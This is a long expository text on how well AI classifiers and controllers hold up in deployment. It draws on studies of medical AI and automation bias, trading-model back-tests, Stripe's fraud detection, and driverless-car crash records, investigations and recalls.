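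An eye specialist may be more accurate than AI software but cannot detect disease in patients who never attend, so getting more patients examined can matter more than a few points of accuracy. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. The trial was too small to show whether the AI examinations prevented any loss of sight, which is especially rare at that age.

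### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Most medical AI still leaves the decision to a clinician, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Clinicians sometimes miss them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to automated suggestions.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

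| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient would suffer, so they may have been less careful than at work. But the suggestions were wrong unusually often, which should have made it easier to notice the system was unreliable.

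These results matter for any safety argument that relies on a human check. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and an inexperienced radiologist in 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. But if the radiologist is wrong in 80% of the cases the software gets wrong, as in this experiment, both are wrong in 4%. A developer who tests the software and the radiologist separately and assumes their errors are independent would underestimate how often both are wrong by a factor of four.

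Explaining the software's reasoning may not stop its errors from misleading clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points. With added images that highlighted what had influenced the model, accuracy was still about 9 points below the accuracy without AI, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

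A human check may also weaken over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill, a hospital could not assume they would perform as well as before when the software failed.

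The Aletta robot finds the vein and inserts the needle itself, while its supervisor mostly checks tubes and responds to alerts. Someone watching three machines is unlikely to notice a wrongly chosen vein in the seconds before the needle goes in. The Doppler check and the motion sensors therefore protect against that error more than the supervisor does. The supervisor is better placed to help a patient who faints.

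### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Once a device is on sale, regulators rely heavily on reports of problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices on the FDA's list and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for most of them.

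A company can recall a device without taking it off the market, for example by sending users a software update or a warning. A device with no recalls is not necessarily safer than one with several, because a company can only correct faults that someone has found. Users have more opportunities to notice faults in a widely used device, and a company that monitors its products closely may recall them more often than a careless one.

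Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports in the FDA's database to 823 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for nearly all the reports. The database does not show how often clinicians used each device, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate of harm or to conclude that the other products rarely fail.

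Even a close reading of a device report may not reveal whether AI played a part. If a report records only that a scanner stopped working, the cause could be the AI or a broken cable. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI and found that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

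Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn of, but individual doctors in the United States mostly report voluntarily. Doctors are more likely to notice a machine that stops than a classifier that gives a plausible wrong answer. If software misses a cancer on a mammogram and the radiologist agrees, nothing appears to have gone wrong at the time. Another doctor may diagnose the cancer a year later without knowing that software had read the first image. Gommers and colleagues found the 82 interval cancers in the AI group because they followed every woman. A hospital that waited for incident reports would probably have learned of very few.

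Under-reporting hides missed diagnoses more than visible breakdowns, so devices that fail silently look safer than they are. A hospital can find some of the missed diagnoses by checking a random sample of negative results or by linking its screening records to later diagnoses.

In September 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* database of authorisations, recalls and adverse-event reports listed no recalls or adverse events for the Aletta's device type. The agency had authorised the robot only the month before, so there had been little time for American patients to use it or for rare injuries to be reported.

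## Finance: back-tests, field records and trading limits

Banks used neural networks on a large scale in the 1990s. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe a cheque reader that was already in commercial use and read several million cheques a day. A neural network recognised the individual characters, and the rest of the system chose the sequence that made the most plausible amount.

Banks at the time considered automatic cheque reading worthwhile if the software read 50% of cheques correctly, misread no more than 1% and left the other 49% to human operators. By that standard, one in 51 of the cheques the software accepts may be misread, an error rate of about 2%. A bank that processes a million cheques a day could therefore record up to 10,000 wrong amounts daily. The bank can tolerate these errors partly because the cheque shows the right amount, so staff can correct a mistake once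 someone notices it.

Abstention works well for cheques because an operator can read a rejected one in seconds. No operator can look up the right answer for a price forecast, because it is not yet known. If a bank blocks a payment as suspected fraud, nobody may ever find out whether the payment was genuine.

### Forecasts from the order book

A limit order book is an exchange's list of buy and sell orders waiting to be matched. Each order states a quantity and a price limit, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. The highest buy price in the book is the best bid, and the lowest sell price is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price. A market order instead trades immediately at the best price on the other side of the book.

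Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) explain in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* how researchers turn this list into a classification task. The network receives a series of snapshots of the book. Each snapshot contains the price and quantity at the ten best levels on each side, 40 numbers in all. The network predicts whether the price will rise, fall or stay stable.

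The true label depends on the current mid-price, *m*, and the average of the next *k* mid-prices, *a*. The move counts as up if *a* > *m*(1 + θ), as down if *a* < *m*(1 − θ), and as stable otherwise. Researchers choose the threshold θ. In the most widely used dataset, they set it so that the three classes were roughly equally common at one forecast distance, without considering trading costs.

A trader who acts on a correct label can therefore lose money. Suppose that the best bid is $30.00 and the best ask is $30.02, so the mid-price is $30.01. If θ is 0.02%, an average rise of just over 0.6 cents counts as up. But a trader who buys at $30.02 and later sells at the best bid breaks even only when that bid reaches $30.02. If the spread stays the same, the mid-price has to rise by 2 cents, more than three times the threshold for an up label.

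Researchers usually score these classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. For the "up" class, precision (*P*) is the share of "up" labels that are right, and recall (*R*), or sensitivity, is the share of true rises that the network labels "up". The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), averaged over the three classes and given as a percentage. A perfect classifier scores 100, and random guessing among three equally common classes scores about 33.

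### Old networks on new shares

Prata and colleagues re-tested 15 networks, most of them from research papers published between 2017 and 2022. The developers had all used the same public dataset, FI-2010, which covers five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010. Prata and colleagues first trained and tested the networks again on that dataset. They then did the same with six shares from the American exchange NASDAQ, using ten trading days from July 2021 and ten from February 2022, when the crisis that led up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine made prices more volatile. These are the average F1 scores for four of the networks:

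| Network | Developers' own score | Re-test on FI-2010 | NASDAQ, 2021 | NASDAQ, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DEEPLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| TRANSLOB | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| MLP | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |

TRANSLOB, the network with the highest reported score, fell 28 points short of that score even before it was tested on new data. Prata and colleagues suggest that missing code and undisclosed settings explain some of the failures to reproduce published results, so TRANSLOB's developers may have had a better version. BINCTABL scored slightly higher than its developers had reported, but lost more than 20 points on the new shares.

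The researchers retrained every network on the American shares instead of reusing models trained on Finnish data, so the lower scores show that the designs themselves worked less well in the newer market. Prata and colleagues offer two explanations: NASDAQ is busier and more efficient, and developers may have fitted their designs too closely to FI-2010. FI-2010 was still of some use for ranking, since the same six networks led on the 2021 data, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from about 42 points to 8.

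The team also simulated trading on three days of the July 2021 data. The simulated trader started with $10,000, bought one share on an "up" label and sold on a "down" label if it had one to sell. It paid no fees and, because it traded at the mid-price, no spread. Even without these costs, the strategy made money on only two of the six shares, the two with the highest daily returns. Most of the networks lost money on the two shares that fell most. Three days are too few to judge a trading strategy, but the results seem to have depended more on the share than on how well the network predicted its price, much as in the Buy, Hold and Sell example above.

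### Later networks

Berti and Kasneci (2025), in *TLOB*, introduced a network that beat the earlier ones on FI-2010 and also tested it on newer data. Berti had worked on the 2023 re-test too. The scores at the shortest and longest forecast distances were:

| Data | Shortest distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| FI-2010 | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| Intel, 2015 | 80.2 | 50.1 |
| Bitcoin, 2023 | 74.7 | 41.5 |
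| Tesla, 2015 | 60.5 | 39.8 |

On FI-2010 the score rises as the model forecasts further ahead, although those forecasts should be harder. The labels may be part of the reason. Berti and Kasneci kept the original labels for FI-2010, but for Intel and Tesla they used a new labelling method that smooths past as well as future prices. The FI-2010 results in the table therefore differ from the Intel and Tesla results in labelling method as well as market.

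Berti and Kasneci then set θ for Tesla to the average spread, so that "up" and "down" would mean moves large enough to cover the main cost of trading. At a distance of 100 steps, the score fell from 39.8 to 36.5, and at 200 steps it was 30.8. They could not run this test on Intel, because 99.99% of the moves would have counted as stable. A network could score 80 on Intel under the ordinary labels even though almost none of the moves it forecast would have covered the spread. Berti and Kasneci say their methods are not ready for live trading, and left an analysis of profit to later work.

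They also argue that markets are becoming harder to predict because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. The network scored 66.9 on one day of Intel trading in 2012 and 60.2 on one day in 2015. A day contains hundreds of thousands of orders, but the same news and market mood affect them all, so the difference could easily come from the two days chosen rather than from a longer-term change in the market.

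Networks have since become smaller and faster, but their forecasts still get worse further ahead. Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, fed two small networks the individual orders and cancellations instead of snapshots. One of the two had the best average score in 11 of 12 comparisons with earlier designs. For Apple shares, the best score was 66.7 for forecasts about half a second ahead, but only 40.0 for forecasts ten times as far ahead. A live system would fall somewhat short of even these scores, because the researchers calculated the threshold between "stable" and the other classes from the whole test period, and a trader at the start of that period could not have known it.

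A trader does not have to act on every forecast, so a weak classifier might still be useful if it can abstain. Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UQ-LOB* on 5.2 billion order-book events for seven cryptocurrencies. For forecasts five seconds ahead, their classifier's F1, averaged over the "up" and "down" classes only, was 45 on all cases and 56 on the tenth where it was most confident. Some of the gain arises because the confident cases contain fewer stable prices, so even random labels would score higher on them.

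A second version of their system forecast the size of the move, with a range that should contain the result 95% of the time. The range contained it only about 90% of the time, so results fell outside it almost twice as often as the system predicted. The 68% range contained the result almost exactly as often as it should. A firm that checked only ordinary days could therefore believe the system was well calibrated and still underestimate its chance of a large loss. Edward Manoharan and colleagues do not claim that either version is profitable.

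### How back-tests mislead

A back-test is a trial of a trading strategy on past data. Back-tests cost little and risk no money, so it is easy to run too many. Suppose an analyst tests 100 worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An investor who sees only the best result cannot tell whether it came from luck or skill.

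The usual protection is to set aside a final stretch of data and use it once, after choosing the strategy. This stops working if the analyst dislikes the result, changes the strategy and tests again on the same data. Researchers in a field can collectively make the same mistake when they keep comparing new designs on the same few test days, as they did with FI-2010.

Back-tests also often omit costs, and analysts cannot always correct this by subtracting the fees at the end. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) examined simulated trading on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. A fee leaves less money in the account, which can make a later trade smaller or impossible, so a strategy may make different trades with fees than without them. The simulations also relied on old prices. For the 162 orders that went through in one set of fee-free runs, the median age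 of the order book used to make the decision was more than six minutes.

A very fast strategy can lose a trade because of a delay of milliseconds. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports steady back-tested profits from trades that typically lasted one or two seconds, but warns that live trading may not produce the same profits. A real order takes time to arrive and may queue behind others at the same price. A back-test that fills every order at the displayed price will include trades that a faster competitor would have taken.

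The trader's own orders also change prices. Suppose 1,000 shares are on sale at each of $30.02, $30.03 and $30.04. A market order for 3,000 shares is filled at an average of $30.03. A back-test that prices the whole order at the best ask understates the cost by $30, and one that uses a mid-price of $30.01 understates it by $60.

Replaying the recorded order book can capture this direct cost, but not the reactions of other traders. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), the historical orders arrive as they originally did, whatever the simulated trader does. In a real market, other traders may see a large purchase and raise their prices before it is complete.

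Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built a simulator that responds to the user's trades. They used two years of data to estimate how often each kind of order arrives in each state of the book, then added the effect of the user's trades on the price. The simulated price moves against a large order while it is in progress and partly returns afterwards. They warn that a simulator without this effect "overstates profits and understates risk". In their trials, profit became highly sensitive to how the simulated trader carried out its orders, so two firms with the same classifier could get very different results.

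A firm can learn more from trading small amounts of real money than from a back-test, but small orders barely move prices, so their success may not carry over to large ones. Firms have little reason to publish these results, which could help their competitors, so outsiders mostly see back-tests. *Deep limit order book forecasting* found that even high forecasting power on NASDAQ shares did not necessarily give signals that a trader could act on.

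### Fraud labels that come late or never

Payment companies publish a little more about the classifiers they use daily. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has a fraud detection system called Radar. According to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment and decides in less than a tenth of a second. Since mid-2022 it has used a deep neural network alone; before that, it combined one with decision trees. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that, by default, Radar blocks payments it labels high risk.

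Stripe says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, about 1,000 would then be fraudulent, and Radar would block 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. If it caught 80%, about 56% would be. Stripe does not give the share of fraud that Radar catches, or say whether the one in 1,000 includes blocked attempts. If it excludes them, a larger share of the blocked payments would be fraudulent than calculated here.

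The company can't measure these errors simply by waiting. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat explains that the true label normally comes from a cardholder disputing a charge, which may take a week or two months. A team that trains a new model at the end of December therefore has to leave out the latest payments, because many of the frauds among them still look legitimate. The newest test data are two months old when the model is deployed.

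A blocked payment has no outcome at all, since no money moves and no cardholder complains. Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of the suspicious payments through and see what happened. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers, in which the system would normally block every payment with a fraud score above 50 but lets 5% of them through:

| Fraud score | Payments | Allowed through | Fraud observed | Estimated total fraud |
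|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each suspicious payment that goes through stands for 20, so the 4,000 observed frauds represent an estimated 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds the classifier missed gives a total of 90,000, so its sensitivity is 89%, and 80% of its high-risk labels are correct. Without the random sample, the company would know about the 10,000 missed frauds but not how many legitimate customers it had turned away.

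The sample costs money because the company knowingly allows some fraud. Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each payment let through then counts as 1/*p* payments, where *p* is its chance of getting through. Sampling this way saves money but can make the estimate less stable. A payment with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 payments, so one unexpected result can change the total a lot.

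The missing outcomes also affect training. Manapat describes a model that Stripe retrained after a year of blocking. It used the same method and features as its predecessor but did much worse. He attributes most of the decline to Stripe's own blocking, which had removed much of the fraud from the new model's training data. This explanation fits the way the data were produced, but criminals may also have learned to avoid detection, and he gives no experiment that separates the two causes. The remedy was to train on the random sample as well, with the same weights.

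Criminals change their methods. Stripe says that fraud has shifted from mostly stolen cards towards a mixture that includes card testing, in which criminals rapidly try many card numbers to find out which ones work. More recently, it has described people who open one free trial after another to obtain computing power without paying. Unlike a vein in an ultrasound image, a thief can adapt to the classifier, and one who finds a type of payment that gets through will use it again. Last year's error rate may therefore be too optimistic, even if the company measured it perfectly.

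Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* puts the fraud that Radar blocked in 2025 at $110 billion. This must be an estimate, because nobody could observe whether the blocked payments would have proved fraudulent. It may also far exceed the losses prevented, since a thief whose payment fails can try again with the same card.

### Limits that ignore the forecast

Some safeguards work regardless of the classifier's label. Radar lets a business add its own rules, such as Manapat's example of blocking any payment over $100. Even if the network misclassifies a payment, the loss on it cannot exceed $100. But the rule also blocks large orders from honest customers, and a thief can still make many payments of $99.

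Trading firms use similar limits. Software checks each order before it leaves the firm and rejects it if it is too large or priced too far from the market. An exposure cap limits the total value of what the firm holds, and a kill switch cancels waiting orders and stops new ones. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require algorithmic trading firms to limit the value and volume of their orders and be able to cancel them all at once.

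In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the American broker Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fault was in ordinary code, not a neural network. A working cap on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders much earlier, and the same kind of cap could stop orders from a classifier that kept labelling prices "up".

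Exchanges also have limits that cover the whole market. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading was halted four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects news or malfunctioning software, but it does not protect a firm with a bad position, because the firm cannot sell until trading resumes.

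How much a limit guarantees depends on what it restricts. If a firm buys shares without borrowing and never holds more than $1 million of them, it cannot lose more than $1 million on the shares it holds at any one time. But losses from repeated trading can add up to more than that over a year. If the firm loses 0.05% each time it buys and sells $1 million of shares, doing so 1,000 times would cost $500,000, even though every order was within the cap. A daily loss limit would stop this earlier, but if the price falls sharply overnight, the firm may pass the limit before it can sell. Short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, has no maximum loss because the price can keep rising.

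These limits do not depend on a confusion matrix and still apply when the market changes, so they are useful for constraining a classifier that nobody fully understands. However, they do not show whether its decisions are good. A program that never trades satisfies all of them, and a strategy that loses a little money every day might too.

A verified controller would need a stronger guarantee, for instance that the probability of losing more than $100,000 in a day is below 1%. Its designers would need the classifier's error rates and a model of how prices move after each action. Both are hard to obtain in a market. In the Bitcoin data that Edward Manoharan and colleagues used, prices were stable over five seconds in 70% of the training cases but only 27% of the test cases, which came a few weeks later. A proof based on the training figures would have relied on assumptions that were false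 by the test period.

In the published re-tests, Prata and colleagues evaluated forecasts and simulated some trades, while Berti and Kasneci evaluated only forecasts. Neither group tried to verify a trading controller. A firm with a verified controller would still need its order caps and kill switch to limit the damage if the market model used to verify the controller turned out to be wrong.

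## Transport: fleet crash records and accident investigations

A trading firm can cap its loss from a wrong label, but a single wrong action by a car can kill someone. Transport does, however, have better public evidence than finance. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. After some accidents, investigators have also published what the software recognised and what the car then did. Crash records show how often the whole system fails, and investigations can show which part failed.

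### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, and so the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel. Its human crash rates are based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the cities, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service.

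The researchers divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and no type was significantly more common. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports the company must file with NHTSA.

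Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the human rate in the same city makes a large difference. On Waymo's safety data page, the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If Waymo compared itself with a single national rate, it could appear to become safer just by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

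The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. People report only about half of all crashes, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The IIHS researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at human rates. If a looser standard had added 50% more crashes, the reduction would have been 52%, so it is much more certain that Waymo crashed less often than by exactly how much.

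Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving newer cars with modern driver assistance. These were liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes in which another driver was clearly at fault.

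Waymo's own figures now cover more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. EVwire gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which imply these approximate totals:

| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 |

The 94% reduction in the top row is based on only about three crashes. Assuming the human rate is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99% because of chance alone. Even the low end would be a large improvement on human drivers.

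### New cities, new software and near misses

These records are good evidence about Waymo's whole system in the cities where it has driven most, but much weaker evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, far too few to show that Waymo's death rate is low.

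Results also vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo vehicles had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. They had 4% more in Austin, but Waymo had driven much less there, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither the IIHS study nor the one by Kusano and colleagues covers Waymo's public freeway rides, which began in November 2025, after both study periods.

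Waymo's software also changes. The company now drives about 4 million miles a week. At its past rates, it would have an injury crash roughly every two or three days, but a serious one only every 18 weeks. Engineers could notice within weeks if a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, but they might need a year or more to distinguish a doubling of serious crashes alone from bad luck.

Mileage is missing for the other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types at every operator that reports to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage. But the mix cannot show whether a company is safe. If most of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, it may have unusually many of those or unusually few crashes of other types.

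Crash rates also don't show how much each component contributed to the result. A low rate may come from an accurate classifier, a cautious controller, good maps or a decision to keep cars off the road in bad weather. The rates also leave out errors that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Accident investigations and recalls provide some of this missing detail.

### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

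On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software recorded:

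| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

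The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels more than 110 metres in that time. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted her path from the labels it gave her instead. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Several seconds of positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, even if every label was wrong. In the mailing-list post *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety engineer PBL pointed out that this design did not allow for a rule to avoid any moving object on a collision course, whatever it was.

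According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. It dropped the plan moments later, when it labelled her a moving bicycle on a collision course. By 1.2 seconds before impact it had detected the danger, but the car did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency braking so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently.

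After the delay, the controller was designed to brake at up to 7 m/s² if that would avoid the collision, and otherwise only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. It therefore braked gently even when hard braking could have made an unavoidable impact less severe. In this crash, the slowdown began about 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber relied on the operator to respond in emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her inattention as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also cites Uber's failure to do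 enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

The accident therefore involved a perception error, a prediction method that made the error worse, and a controller that handled it badly. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. It was about 50 metres away when the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle for the second time. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car could have stopped in time.

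Whether a verified controller would have done better depends on what its model included. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) set out typical assumptions in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. At each time step *k*, the perception component's output is *y*ₖ = *g*(*x*ₖ) + *v*ₖ, where *x*ₖ is the true state, *g*(*x*ₖ) is the part of it that the controller needs, such as the car's position in its lane, and *v*ₖ is the perception error. Engineers use recorded runs to find limits that the error should stay within throughout a new run, with a chosen probability such as 95%. They then calculate every state the car could reach and check that none is unsafe.

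This kind of check could have exposed the flaw in Uber's controller. A model that included a person crossing the road and a one-second delay would have shown the car reaching her. Designers could also have required the car to slow down while the label was unstable, as it was for more than a second in this crash. But the error limits hold only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, so Uber would have needed recordings of people crossing with bicycles away from crosswalks. Geng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car. Engineers know how a car responds to its brakes, but they don't know what a pedestrian will do next, so a road with pedestrians is much harder to model.

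Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which accident the software had to avoid.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman beneath it, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

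Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and they published their findings in January 2024. The software had registered a collision but classified it as an impact to the side of the car. It had also lost track of the woman, although a camera on the car's side still showed her legs. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

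The perception system misread the type of collision and lost track of the person, and the controller then treated the label as certain. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a minor bump, because a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is terrible if someone is underneath. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone in a control room looks at the camera images. The car should then stay where it is whenever the chance of a person beneath it exceeds 1 in 10,000, so a "side impact" label would have to be extraordinarily reliable to justify moving.

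A verified controller could have addressed this failure if its designers had thought to include a person under the car as a possible state. They would also have needed the collision classifier's error rates, which are hard to measure because serious collisions are rare. In this case, a simple rule requiring the car to remain stationary after any contact that might involve a person, until a human had checked, would have been enough. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in similar cases.

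The case also shows how much field evidence depends on what companies disclose. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

### Waymo's recalls

For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may go. Waymo owns its cars and generally recalls all that have the affected software, so the number of vehicles in a recall reflects the size of its fleet rather than how many cars showed the fault. The fault descriptions in the recall reports it files with NHTSA are more useful than the vehicle counts.

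In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how harmful a collision with it would be. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The recall covered 672 cars, and Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

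The underlying mistake was in perception, since the software detected the pole but underrated it. A controller designed to avoid every object would not have hit the pole, but it would also have stopped for plastic bags. A verified controller could have balanced these risks if its designers had known how often the software underrated solid objects, but that would have been hard to measure. The fault required a combination of conditions that a test set might never contain: a low score, a gap in the map, a pole in the car's intended path and no other nearby object that the car would avoid. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covering 1,212 cars, dealt with a similar problem involving gates and chains.

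Another recall shows why engineers cannot assume that errors are independent. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes such an encounter as "exceptionally rare". But the two cars had the same software and met the same unusual object, so after the first failed, the second was quite likely to fail too. A proof of a controller's safety that treated these errors as independent would have understated the risk.

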